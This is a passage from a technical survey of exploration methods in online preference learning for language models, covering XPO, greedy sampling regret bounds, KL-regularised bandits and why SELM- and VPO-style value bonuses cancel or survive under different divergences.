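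This failure differs from the gap between offline and online training that Tang and colleagues measured, because here the learner fails even though it always samples from its current policy. The bound also doesn't contradict later work proving that greedy sampling, a related scheme, can have regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, since the bound concerns how the amount of data needed depends on β.

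### The algorithm

XPO takes a number of rounds T, a KL weight β and a bonus weight κ.

1. Set the first policy π₁ to π_ref and start with no comparisons.
2. In round t, draw a prompt x, one response y from the current policy πₜ and a second response y′ from the reference policy.
3. Ask the annotator which response is better, and add the labelled pair to the earlier ones.
4. Choose as πₜ₊₁ the policy that minimises

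   κ · Σ log π(y′ᵢ | xᵢ) + t · L_DPO(π),

   where the sum runs over the t rounds so far and L_DPO is the usual DPO loss, averaged over their pairs.
5. After T rounds, return whichever policy has the highest J, which the developer can estimate on held-out data.

The added sum is a likelihood term. Minimising it lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses, whether they won or lost their comparisons. With κ = 0, XPO is online DPO with a different source for the second response.

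In the two-response example, any positive κ solves the problem after one round. The first pair is probably b against b, so the DPO loss is the same for both available policies. The likelihood term breaks the tie in favour of the policy that gives b less probability. At β = 0.05 this is the optimal policy, which gives b only about 0.05%. The next round compares a with b.

Drawing the second response from the reference policy matters for the theory because every response the policy tries is then compared with the same baseline. Xie and colleagues warn that if both responses come from the current policy, the algorithm can fail to explore when β is small, even if the reference policy covers the good responses well. Their guarantee also holds if the second response comes from any other fixed source. It can also come from a policy chosen at random from all those so far, but the guarantee then depends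 on a more general measure than the one below.

### Why lowering a probability amounts to optimism

A policy trained with DPO implies both rewards and an estimate of how much reward is achievable. XPO uses this estimate to add optimism, because it has no reward model whose uncertain estimates it could raise.

For each prompt, the highest achievable value of J is β log Z(x), the term that cancels in DPO's loss. Xie and colleagues write it as V⋆(x), and DPO's formula for the reward then becomes

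V⋆(x) = r(x, y) − β log(π⋆(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)),

and this holds for every response y separately. Replacing π⋆ with a candidate policy π, and y with a reference sample y′, gives the best value that π implies is achievable. The reward of y′ and its reference probability are fixed, so lowering log π(y′) by 1 raises the implied value by β. A policy that makes reference samples less likely therefore implies that something better exists.

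In the example where the reference policy gives C a probability of 0.0001, an ordinary response has a reward of 0. The reference policy implies an achievable value of 0. A policy that gives C a probability of 69% implies a value of 0.116, which is the true optimum. A policy that gives C 99% implies a value of 0.46 and a reward of 1.38 for C, both of which are too high.

An identity at the centre of the proof shows why this helps. Writing r̂(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for the policy's implied reward, and leaving out the prompt, the shortfall of any policy is

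J(π⋆) − J(π) = β · E[log π(y′) − log π⋆(y′)] + E[(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) − (r(y) − r(y′))],

where y comes from π and y′ from the reference. The first part is positive when the policy underestimates what is achievable. The second part is the error in its implied rewards, comparing its own responses with the reference's.

If π is still the reference policy, the second part is zero, so the first part accounts for the entire shortfall of 0.116. The likelihood term reduces the first part, but the DPO loss does not. If the likelihood term reduces it too much, the first part becomes negative. The shortfall can't be negative, so the second part must then be positive, which means the policy overrates the responses it now produces. The next round compares those responses with the reference's, so the DPO loss can correct the mistake.

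On average, the likelihood term rewards distance from the reference policy in any direction, regardless of how well a response has been tested. Exploration happens because the DPO loss penalizes moving probability to responses that have lost comparisons, but not moving it to untested ones.

### The guarantee and its coverage measure

The main theorem makes four assumptions:

- Preferences follow Bradley–Terry, with rewards between 0 and R_max.
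- The set of allowed policies, Π, contains the optimal one.
- No allowed policy differs too much from the reference: |log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))| is at most V_max/β for every response.
- The developer finds the exact minimum in step 4 every time.

For a suitably chosen κ, the returned policy's shortfall is then, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant, at most

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T).

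The proof bounds the average shortfall over all rounds, so regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. The number of rounds needed to get within a distance ε of the optimum is proportional to C_cov/ε² and no longer includes the factor e^(1/β).

The coverability coefficient, C_cov, is the largest ratio π(y | x)/μ(y | x) that any allowed policy π reaches on any response, where μ is the single distribution that best covers all the allowed policies at once. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes this as best-case coverage, in contrast to the possibly poor coverage of the fixed reference policy. If the allowed policies are just the reference and the optimum from the example with C, an even mixture of the two covers both, so C_cov is at most 2, whereas the largest ratio between the optimum and the reference is about 6,900. The learner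 never has to sample from μ, although the theorem's choice of κ depends on C_cov.

XPO's advantage therefore depends on how much structure the allowed policies have. If they include one policy concentrated on each of K responses, with nothing linking the responses, then C_cov = K. If response C is one of 10,000 unrelated responses that the reference policy produces equally often, XPO may have to try thousands of them in turn, and passive exploration would do about as well. XPO has an advantage when the reference policy produces the good response much less often than it would if it chose evenly among the real alternatives. For a language model, the general upper limit on C_cov is the number of possible token sequences. Xie and colleagues expect the true value to be far smaller because the policies are related, but they do not estimate it.

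The number of rounds in the theorem no longer grows exponentially with 1/β, but it still grows exponentially with the reward range. It contains a factor of e^(4R_max), which is about 55 for a range of 1 and about 500 million for a range of 5. At ordinary values of β, the lower bound is a serious problem only when reward gaps are large, and XPO's guarantee is also weak in that case because of this factor. Xie and colleagues considered the factor intrinsic to Bradley–Terry, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, gave an algorithm without it. They attribute the factor to the reference sampling in step 2, and Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that this sampling can fail for a long time regardless of the bonus weight.

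Exact minimisation is also a demanding assumption. The likelihood term makes the objective non-convex even for simple log-linear policies, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. Xie and colleagues expect the optimisation to get harder as β approaches zero, which is where XPO is supposed to help most.

### XPO in language-model training

Xie and colleagues tested XPO with the open recipe from Dong and colleagues. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a preference model to label a large batch of new pairs in each round. The baseline was the same procedure with κ = 0.

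| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO, round 3 | XPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, adjusted for length) | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 53.4 | 61.8 | 59.7 |

XPO finished about two points ahead on each chat benchmark. But Xie and colleagues caution that win rates on these benchmarks can differ by 3 to 4 points between training runs with different random seeds, so the gains could be due to chance. XPO was slightly behind on both benchmarks after the first round and ahead after the second. This could be because exploration lowers performance at first and then improves the data, but it could also be seed variation.

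Dong and colleagues' final model, which generated four times as many responses as XPO, scored lower than XPO on Arena-Hard (23.1 against 27.2) and higher on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7 against 29.4). The DPO baseline also beat their model on Arena-Hard, so exploration does not explain all of XPO's lead there.

The experiment departs from the algorithm in the theorem. Xie and colleagues sampled both responses from the current policy, which they warn about in the paper, and applied the likelihood term to the responses in the preference pairs, including the winners. The bonus was also tiny, with β set to 0.1 and κ set to 0.00001 in the first round, 0.000005 in the second and 0 in the third. At the start of training, each pair pushes the two log-probabilities apart with a force of β/2, or 0.05, which is 5,000 times the bonus's force in the first round. A weak push in a constant direction can still matter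 where the pushes from conflicting comparisons cancel, but the experiment is poor evidence that optimism caused the gains.

Two years later, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used XPO as a baseline for their method, DEPO, in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also reported error margins. After three rounds on a similar Llama 3 model, XPO beat the starting model in 72.9 ± 0.6% of comparisons on prompts like those in training, against 72.5 ± 0.7% for DPO. XPO scored 38.2 ± 0.7 on AlpacaEval 2, against 36.1 ± 0.6 for DPO, and XPO and DPO were level on the chat benchmark MT-Bench. XPO's scores on both benchmarks match those that Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 to the last published digit, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation.

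Zhang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model, using test results to decide which of two programs was better. With XPO, the model solved 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points more problems at each level of difficulty than with DPO, but the researchers give no error margins for this comparison.

An analysis of the collected comparisons gives more direct evidence on exploration. It represents each pair by the difference between the two responses' internal features in the language model and measures how widely those differences spread. The ten directions with the most variation accounted for 69% of the total under DPO and 62% under XPO. XPO's comparisons were therefore somewhat more varied, though an overall measure of spread was only slightly higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.73 for DPO.

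Part of XPO's advantage may come from its longer responses. Chen and colleagues found that its responses on AlpacaEval 2 were about 4% longer than DPO's (2,346 against 2,257 on average) and attributed this to the likelihood term. Each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a factor below 1, so a term that favours low probabilities also favours longer responses.

### What limits the bonus

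DPO has no separate KL penalty, so it keeps the policy close to the reference policy only through the implied rewards of responses that someone has compared. XPO's likelihood term has no lower limit, since log π(y′) goes to minus infinity as π(y′) goes to zero. If C has never appeared in a comparison, nothing in the objective stops the policy from moving all its probability to C, or to an untested response that is worse than the reference policy's.

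New comparisons provide a limit, but only if κ is small enough. Return to the example with β = 0.1, and suppose that every comparison is now between C and an ordinary response. C wins 73% of the time, as its reward advantage of 1 implies. With unlimited data, minimising XPO's objective gives these results:

| κ | Probability of C |
|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 69% |
| 0.001 | 77% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% |
| above 0.027 | no minimum; tends to 100% |

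The last threshold is β times the share of comparisons that C loses. Those losses hold C's implied reward down, and above the threshold the bonus outweighs them. If only a tenth of the comparisons include C, the threshold is a tenth as high.

Even a safe κ leaves a permanent bias if it stays constant, because each new comparison adds a sample to the likelihood term. The theorem avoids this with a κ that is proportional to β and shrinks like 1/√T as the planned number of rounds T grows, so the comparisons eventually outweigh the bonus. The experiment's schedule, which ended at zero, has a similar effect.

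The theorem's other safeguard is a cap on how far any allowed policy can differ from the reference. The language-model version uses a rough substitute, clipping the log-ratio in the exploration term at ±500. This limit is loose, since a response's probability can change by a factor of about 10²¹⁷ before clipping takes effect.

Xie and colleagues report only one schedule for κ. Tests of related bonuses suggest that too large a weight is worse than none. When Zhang and colleagues doubled DEPO's default weight, its win rate on AlpacaEval prompts fell from 92.8% to 89.6%, below the 91.2% that DPO reached with no bonus. Li and colleagues found that their bonus worked when it was between a millionth and a hundredth of the main loss. Larger bonuses interfered with training, and smaller ones made no difference. They also prove that some theoretically motivated bonuses cancel out of the loss, though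 XPO's term, as implemented, does not.

Another way to limit the damage is to apply the bonus only to rejected responses, as Li and colleagues do, so that it does not lower the probability of preferred ones. In ENPO, their method for general preferences, Nan and colleagues reverse the sign of the likelihood term so that it raises the probability of the learner's own recent responses. This is meant to stabilize the update, while a separate policy explores.

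## Greedy sampling: the case against added exploration

An exploration bonus is worth its risks only if training explores too little without one. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, October 2025) makes the strongest case so far that training may explore enough without a bonus. The researchers prove that the regret of an algorithm with no bonus grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. They attribute this to the KL penalty, which keeps the policy random and so makes it explore. However, their regret bound also contains a constant that grows exponentially as β shrinks.

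### The algorithm and the bounded-ratio lemma

"Greedy" means that the learner takes its fitted rewards at face value. It still samples responses at random. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and ask the annotator which is better.
2. From a given set of candidate reward functions, choose the one that makes all the recorded choices most probable.
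3. Make the next policy the exact optimum for the fitted reward r̂, π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β).

This is XPO's sampling scheme with an explicit reward model and no bonus. Under general preferences, the learner instead fits a table of win probabilities and uses that table's Nash equilibrium as its next policy.

The proof relies on a short lemma. If every candidate reward lies between 0 and 1, then exp(r̂/β) lies between 1 and e^(1/β), and so does the constant Z(x) that divides it. Therefore

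e^(−1/β) ≤ π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≤ e^(1/β)

for every response and every policy the algorithm can reach. The optimal policy obeys the same limits. So does the equilibrium under general preferences, because win probabilities also lie between 0 and 1.

The KL penalty keeps a greedy learner from abandoning any response, because it leaves each one at least e^(−1/β) of its original probability. In an ordinary bandit problem, which has no such penalty, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only how that option turned out. A greedy learner always picks the option with the highest estimate. If the best option does badly in its first few trials, the learner may never try it again, and regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

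A response's probability can grow by a factor of at most e^(1/β). When the penalty β is strong, this factor is small, so a very rare response can't be very important, and any response that matters to the objective will soon appear by chance. A weak penalty makes the factor large enough to allow rare but important responses, which passive online DPO misses.

### Why the regret is logarithmic

The logarithmic rate comes from the shape of the objective. In an ordinary bandit problem, a small estimation error can make the learner choose the wrong option and lose the whole difference between the two options. Estimation errors shrink roughly like 1/√t after t rounds, and summing them over T rounds gives regret of order √T.

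With a KL penalty, the policy changes smoothly as the fitted rewards change. When the fitted rewards are correct, J is at its maximum, where its slope is zero, so a small error costs an amount proportional to its square. Wu and colleagues use an inequality from earlier work:

J(π⋆) − J(π_r̂) ≤ (1/β) · E[(r̂(x, y) − r(x, y))²],

where π_r̂ is the optimal policy for the fitted reward, and y comes from the optimal policy for some blend of r̂ and the true reward r.

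Suppose two equally good responses each have a reference probability of 50%, and β = 1. If the fitted reward for one is 0.1 too high, the shortfall is about 0.00125. If the error is 0.01, the shortfall is a hundred times smaller, because it scales with the square of the error. Squared errors shrink roughly like 1/t, so the total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly like the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, or log T.

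The inequality measures errors on the blended policy's responses, but the comparisons come from the policies that the learner used. Optimistic algorithms solve this mismatch by raising the reward estimates. If r̂ is at least as high as r everywhere, the current policy can replace the blended one. The same four researchers prove this in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) for a family of penalties that includes KL, and again obtain logarithmic regret.

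Greedy sampling relies on the bounded ratio instead. The probabilities that any two policies within the limits assign to the same response differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β), so the average squared error can grow by at most that factor from one policy to another. The learner therefore doesn't need a bonus, which for general reward functions would require solving a difficult optimisation problem in every round. In exchange, its regret bound includes the same factor.

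The lemma also helps offline, where theorists have usually relied on pessimism. Wu and colleagues prove that a learner can fit a reward to a fixed dataset and use it without a pessimistic correction. The learner gets within ε of the optimum with a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε. The dataset only has to cover the reference policy's responses, because every candidate policy gives each response a probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference policy's. This guarantee has the same exponential factor.

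### A logarithmic rate with an exponential constant

Under Bradley–Terry, with probability at least 1 − δ, online greedy sampling satisfies

Regret(T) ≤ (4/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · d · log(NT/δ).

Here N is the number of candidate reward functions. The eluder dimension, d, measures how often a new comparison can separate candidates that earlier comparisons could not. It can grow with log T, which would make the regret grow like log² T. Wu and colleagues state the theorem with the simpler factor e^(1/β), but their proof gives the larger constant above.

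Setting d and N/δ to 1 shows how large the constant is. A policy within the lemma's limits can fall short by at most 2 in any round, or 2T over T rounds, so the bound is informative only once it drops below 2T.

| β | Largest change in a response's probability | Constant before log T | Rounds before the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 80 | 216 |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 1.2 million | 9.6 million |
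| 0.05 | 485 million times | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

The bound grows logarithmically in every row. At β = 0.2, for example, training for ten times as many rounds adds about 2.8 million to the bound, however long training has already run. But at β = 0.05, no developer could collect enough comparisons for the bound to be useful.

These values of β assume rewards between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1 and a reward range of 5, probabilities can change by a factor of up to e⁵⁰.

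The theorem is consistent with Xie and colleagues' lower bound for passive online DPO because the logarithmic bound holds β fixed as T grows, while the lower bound covers a number of rounds that grows exponentially as β shrinks. Their two-response example also applies to greedy sampling. If the learner breaks ties by assuming equal rewards until the rare response appears, its total regret is at least e^(1/(8β))/16.

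Wu and colleagues leave open whether their exponential factor is necessary. The example implies that some exponential factor is necessary, at least when ties are broken unfavorably. But it could be far smaller than theirs, because the exponent is 1/(8β) in the example and 2/β in their bound.

For general preferences, the best earlier result implied regret of order √T, so a logarithmic bound is a bigger improvement there than under Bradley–Terry. But the constant is much worse, with a term of order e^(9/β)/β³. At β = 1, the full constant is about 130,000.

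Wu and colleagues also compared greedy sampling with optimism in simulations. Each problem had six possible responses, with five numbers describing each prompt and response, and β was 1. Under Bradley–Terry, they gave the optimistic learner an uncertainty bonus weighted 0.3 or 0.5. Averaged over five runs, regret grew at a similar rate with and without the bonus, and greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret.

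Their test for general preferences is less informative about optimism. The original optimistic method was too hard to compute, so they replaced it with a tournament that draws one or three candidates from the current policy and keeps the best. This is plain sampling when there is one candidate, while drawing three favours strong responses, which aren't necessarily the poorly tested ones. Greedy sampling also converged at β = 1/2 and 1/3, but they tried no smaller values, so the simulations don't cover the settings where the theory predicts trouble.

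### Optimism without the exponential factor

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) establishes almost exactly how low regret can go in a simpler setting. This setting has one prompt and K unrelated responses, whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The learner sees a noisy score for each response it tries instead of a comparison.

Their algorithm, KL-UCB, is optimistic. It adds a bonus of √(2 log(TK/δ)/n) to the average score of a response that it has tried n times, caps the total at 1 and computes the KL-regularised policy for these raised scores. The bonus shrinks as the learner gathers evidence. Apart from smaller logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

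(K/β) · log² T.

They also prove that every algorithm, greedy or optimistic, has regret of at least order (K/β) · log(β²T/K) on some problem. The upper and lower bounds differ by about one factor of log T, and both grow only linearly with 1/β.

The logarithmic rate appears only after about K/β² rounds, which is 40,000 rounds with 100 responses and β = 0.05. Before then, the bounds are of order √(KT), as in a bandit problem with no penalty. In simulations with four responses and a million rounds, the worst-case regret grew like √T without a penalty. With a penalty, its growth slowed over time, and it slowed more when the penalty was stronger.

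The exponential factor therefore does not come from the KL-regularised problem, at least in this setting. Optimism can also avoid it with preference feedback. Nan and colleagues' BENPO has logarithmic regret without the factor under general preferences, though each update is harder to compute. But Ji and colleagues' bound is proportional to the number of unrelated responses. That number is enormous for a language model, so the bound is useful only if testing one response also tells us about others.

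Ji and colleagues also warn that low regret on the KL-regularised objective does not guarantee low regret in actual reward. At β = 1, if the reference policy gives a response a probability of 1%, the optimal policy gives it at most 2.7%, however good the response is. Greedy sampling can therefore match the optimal policy quickly and still rarely produce the best response. Exploration is easy under a strong penalty partly because the target policy is so close to the reference.

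### When greedy sampling has the better bound

Optimism does not always have the better guarantee. In September 2026, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension from the greedy bound. Every policy that the learner has used is within a factor of e^(2/β) of the blended policy in the error inequality, so all the past comparisons help to limit the current error. For Bradley–Terry preferences, the regret is then at most of order

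(1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ).

The corresponding bound for optimism is the smaller of two quantities, one of order d/β and the other of order √(dT), leaving out logarithmic factors. Greedy sampling has the better bound when e^(2/β) · log T is smaller than d, up to a constant. Over 10,000 rounds, this requires d to exceed about

- 68 at β = 1,
- 200,000 at β = 0.2,
- 2 × 10¹⁸ at β = 0.05.

Because d can be large for rich classes of reward functions, greedy sampling could have the better bound even at β = 0.2. A rich class usually has a large log N too, but log N appears in both bounds, so it doesn't affect the comparison. For general preferences, the factor is e^(3/β) instead of e^(2/β), so greedy sampling needs a stronger penalty to have the advantage. Wang and colleagues also reduce Wu and colleagues' constant from order e^(9/β)/β³ to e^(1/β)/β if the bound keeps the eluder dimension.

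The regret bounds assume a finite set of candidate functions that includes the true one, and a reference policy that gives every response nonzero probability. Comparing upper bounds also doesn't show which algorithm performs better, since either bound may be far above the actual regret.

Wang and colleagues compared the algorithms in a simulation with three prompts, three responses, five candidate reward functions and noisy scores as feedback. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than optimism when the penalty was strong or moderate. As they lowered the penalty strength β from 2 to 0.0005, optimism eventually did better, because the greedy policy could get stuck on inferior responses.

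This result is in the direction the theory predicts, but at β = 1 it conflicts with Wu and colleagues' simulations, where optimism did slightly better. The experiments used different problems and feedback, and an optimistic learner's performance also depends on the size of its bonus. The evidence comes from small examples and doesn't show which approach is better at ordinary values of β.

### Judging only the top-ranked response

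The regret in these results measures how well the learner reproduces the whole optimal policy, including the probabilities of mediocre responses. A developer may only need to know which response is best, for example when using a reward model to pick one of several answers. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, April 2026) therefore measures temperature-zero regret. In each round, this is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response that the fitted reward ranks highest, averaged over prompts.

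In Kang's version of greedy sampling, both responses come from the current policy. The learner still samples at random during training, but the new measure, temperature-zero regret, doesn't count the quality of those samples. Kang proves that total temperature-zero regret stays below a fixed limit however long training runs.

The proof assumes that under every candidate reward function, the best response scores higher than all the others by at least some fixed margin. It also assumes that the set of candidates is compact, which roughly means that a finite number of them can approximate all the rest. Under these assumptions, any candidate that ranks the wrong response first predicts people's choices worse than the true reward does, by at least a fixed amount. The probability that the comparisons don't show this difference shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so its sum over all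 rounds is finite, and therefore the total regret is too.

With a fixed dataset from the reference policy, the expected error also falls exponentially with the number of comparisons n, while Wu and colleagues' bound on the KL-regularised shortfall falls as 1/n. Identifying the best response can therefore take much less data than learning the right probability for every response.

The bound on total regret doesn't depend on T, but it grows exponentially as β shrinks. If every reward is within B of the reference policy's average, the bound for pairwise comparisons contains a factor of e^(8B/β), which is about 485 million when B = 0.5 and β = 0.2.

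The margin assumption is also hard to satisfy with a language model, where two paraphrases of the best answer should have almost the same reward. Kang interprets the margin as a separation between candidate responses that users could tell apart. Xie and colleagues' two-response example violates the assumption because one of its candidate reward functions gives both responses the same reward. But if that function gave the common response a slightly higher reward, the assumption would hold and the learner could still take exponentially long to sample the better response.

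Kang reran Wu and colleagues' Bradley–Terry simulation with the new measure, using a problem in which the best response led by at least 0.27 on every prompt. Over 50 runs at each of β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the average regret per round was close to zero well before round 100. One candidate reward function scored all six responses equally, so the experiment doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. It still illustrates how quickly a learner can find the best response when there are few responses and they differ clearly.

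### From exact solutions to trained language models

These theorems assume that the learner finds the exact best fit and then the exact optimal policy for it. Except for those of Ji and colleagues, who estimate each response's reward separately, they also assume that the true reward or preference function is among the candidates. If it isn't, more comparisons won't remove the remaining error, and the best fit may change with the policy that collects the data.

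Kang proves that online DPO produces the same policies as greedy sampling, assuming that DPO searches only the policies that the candidate rewards can produce and that both methods choose the same exact minimum. Training a neural network doesn't restrict the search to those policies. The network's implied rewards need not stay between 0 and 1, and a gradient step on one response can change the probabilities of others that nobody has compared. The policy can then move outside the lemma's limits and almost stop producing a good response.

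The drift can be large in practice. In the Anthropic training run that Dong and colleagues cite, the average probability ratio exceeded e²⁵. With rewards between 0 and 1, an exact solution can reach that ratio only if β is 0.04 or lower. The run's rewards may have had a wider range, so the policy could have stayed within the limits, but limits that wide would make the greedy guarantee useless.

The theorems also require a fixed reference policy. If a developer replaces the reference with the latest policy after every round, each update can change a response's probability by another factor of up to e^(1/β). After ten updates at β = 1, the probability can change by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A response's probability then has no permanent lower limit, and the policy can collapse as it does in the iterated IPO map at α = 1.

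In the theorems, the learner also refits after every comparison, over many rounds. The XPO experiments run for only three rounds, and over so few, whether the first batches contain the good responses matters more than whether regret grows like log T or √T.

Wu and colleagues tested greedy sampling only in small simulations and call for larger experiments. The closest evidence from language models is Xie and colleagues' comparison of an online DPO baseline with XPO, which adds an exploration bonus. XPO's small lead could be due to chance, and its bonus was too weak to test what stronger exploration would add.

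## Exploration bonuses that cancel out, and three repairs

The guarantee for greedy sampling is weak when β is small, so an exploration bonus may still be worth adding in that case. But Li and colleagues prove that one natural design does not change the policy under a KL penalty, because the bonus cancels out of the loss. Two 2024 algorithms that start from this design avoid the problem by fixing a constant that comparisons do not determine. Three newer methods base the bonus on how often the reference policy produces a response, how often similar responses have appeared, or how well past comparisons cover a new one.

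### A bonus for the best achievable value

In May 2024, two teams proposed almost the same bonus. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SELM, and *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPO. Both teams wanted optimism without confidence intervals, which are hard to compute for a neural network's reward estimates.

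Let V(r) be the highest J that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. In its plain form, the method chooses the reward function that minimises

L_BT(r) − κ · V(r),

where L_BT is the Bradley–Terry loss, which is small when r fits the recorded choices. If several reward functions fit equally well, the bonus should favour one under which some policy could do very well.

Suppose the three responses A, B and C again have reference probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and β = 1. The comparisons show that B's reward is 1 higher than A's, but nobody has compared C. Rewards of 0 and 4 for C therefore fit the data equally well. V is 0.40 if C's reward is 0 and 0.71 if it is 4, so the bonus seems to favour 4. The optimal policy would then produce C 27% of the time, and the next round would test it.

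### Why the bonus cancels

DPO's formula for the reward is

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + c(x),

where π is the optimal policy for r and c(x) = β log Z(x). This constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry loss, which becomes L_DPO(π). But β log Z(x) is also the best achievable value for the prompt, so V(r) is the average of c(x) over prompts.

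The whole objective becomes

L_DPO(π) − κ · E[c(x)].

The first term depends only on the policy, and the second only on the constant. Li and colleagues set the constant to zero, as DPO's log-ratio does. The bonus is then zero for every policy, so training gives the same set of policies with or without it. If the constant is free, the bonus still has no effect on the policy, and the objective has no minimum because the learner can keep raising every reward.

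In the example, the learner can add 0.31 to all three rewards in the function that gives C a reward of 0. This raises V to 0.71 without changing the predicted choices or the optimal policy, so the bonus no longer gives the learner any reason to try C.

### How SELM and VPO fix the constant

Mei and colleagues noticed the free constant and removed it. VPO requires the average reward of responses from a fixed calibration policy, π_cal, to be zero. Any reward function can meet this condition after a shift, so the condition rules out no preferences. But the average constant now depends on the policy: it equals −β times the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses from π_cal. Leaving out terms that do not involve π, the loss becomes

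L_DPO(π) + κβ · E[log π(y | x)], with y from π_cal.

SELM reaches the same loss by subtracting the reference policy's average reward from the bonus, which is equivalent to choosing π_cal = π_ref. The added term is XPO's likelihood term. In the example, the bonus after subtraction is 0.11 when C has a reward of 0 and 0.38 when C has a reward of 4, so it favours testing C.

The cancellation lemma therefore applies to the plain bonus but not to the losses that SELM and VPO minimise. Li and colleagues accept in an appendix that it does not apply to SELM's loss. Their objection that VPO assumes an idealised calibration policy is too strong, since any fixed policy will do, including the reference policy. They also object that VPO's code uses rejected responses instead. This is fair, because VPO's theorem needs a calibration policy that does not depend on the algorithm, and the rejected responses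 change as training proceeds.

SELM and VPO still do not track which responses annotators have compared. If a policy gives each response its own adjustable score and converts the scores into probabilities, and π_cal = π_ref, then a gradient step on the likelihood term changes the score of y in proportion to π(y | x) − π_ref(y | x). The term raises the scores of responses that the policy already produces more often than the reference policy does, and lowers the scores of those it produces less often. In the earlier case where the untested C fell from 1% to 0.02% after one round, the term would push C down further. Exact minimisation might still yield a policy that favours C, but gradient training starts in the wrong direction. A language model shares parameters between responses, so the actual change could differ.

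The SELM paper accurately describes the effect as a preference for responses with high implicit reward, but a response can have a high implicit reward because it has won many comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the term lowers the probability of responses from a policy that minimises implicit reward while staying close to the trained policy. That policy is exactly the reference policy, so the theorem adds nothing to the definition of the term.

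VPO's guarantees are weaker than XPO's. With a reward that is linear in d known features, VPO's regret is at most of order e^(2C + C/β) · √(dT), where C limits the size of the reward's parameters, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the mismatch between π_cal and π_ref. At C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 163,000. VPO also draws both responses from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues warn can prevent exploration when β is small.

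SELM's regret bound also grows like √T, and its proof follows XPO's. The bound contains a factor that is exponential in the largest allowed value of |log(π/π_ref)|. The optimal policy's log-ratios grow like 1/β, so this factor can also grow exponentially in 1/β. The theorem covers an algorithm closer to XPO than to the version of SELM that the researchers trained.

Mei and colleagues tested VPO on small bandit problems, averaging results over 50 runs. With ten responses, β = 1 and a well-chosen bonus weight, VPO had slightly higher regret than a learner with no bonus in the first 100 rounds, but lower total regret in the long run. They also report gains from online training on summarisation. For offline training, they reverse the sign of the bonus, which makes the learner pessimistic and pulls the policy towards π_cal.

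### What changes with other divergences

Some developers replace the KL penalty with another measure of distance. Li and colleagues consider penalties of the form β · E[f(u)], where u = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) and y comes from the reference policy. If the reward is β · f′(u), with no added constant, the plain bonus equals β · E[u · f′(u) − f(u)]. This gives a different result for each penalty:

| Penalty | f(u) | Bonus, leaving out constants |
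|---|---|---|
| KL, as used so far | u log u | none |
| Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π) | −log u | average of log u |
| Hellinger distance | 2(1 − √u)² | average of √u |
| Pearson χ² | (u − 1)² | average of u² |

Under forward KL and Hellinger distance, the bonus is highest when the policy equals the reference policy, so it discourages exploration. For example, if the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two responses, moving to a 90/10 split lowers the average of √u from 1 to 0.89.

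The researchers' similar theorem for χ² does not hold. In the same example, moving to 90/10 raises the average of u² from 1 to 1.64, so the bonus favours leaving the reference policy. Their proof shows only that the reference policy is a stationary point of the bonus, and for χ² that point is a minimum.

The free constant matters for these penalties too. If the learner subtracts the reference policy's average reward, as SELM does, the bonus becomes the best achievable value minus that average. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so this difference cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the reference policy is already optimal. The corrected bonus therefore rewards moving away from the reference policy under every penalty in the table. Beyond KL, SELM's correction loses its simple likelihood form but keeps this property, although Li and colleagues say the correction does not extend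 that far.

They also trained language models with the plain bonus. Under forward KL, adding the bonus lowered Mistral's win rate against the starting model from 51.1% to 47.5%. Under Hellinger distance, it lowered Llama 3's from 71.1% to 68.2%. Both drops are several times the standard deviation of repeated runs without the bonus. The other two differences, a fall of 1.2 points and a rise of 0.6, are about the size of that variation.

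### GEB: a bonus that depends on the reference probability

Li and colleagues propose the general exploratory bonus (GEB), which replaces the reward inside V with a modified reward that also depends on the reference probability. Under the KL penalty, the practical loss is

L_DPO(π) − κβ · E[g(π(y | x))], with y from π_ref,

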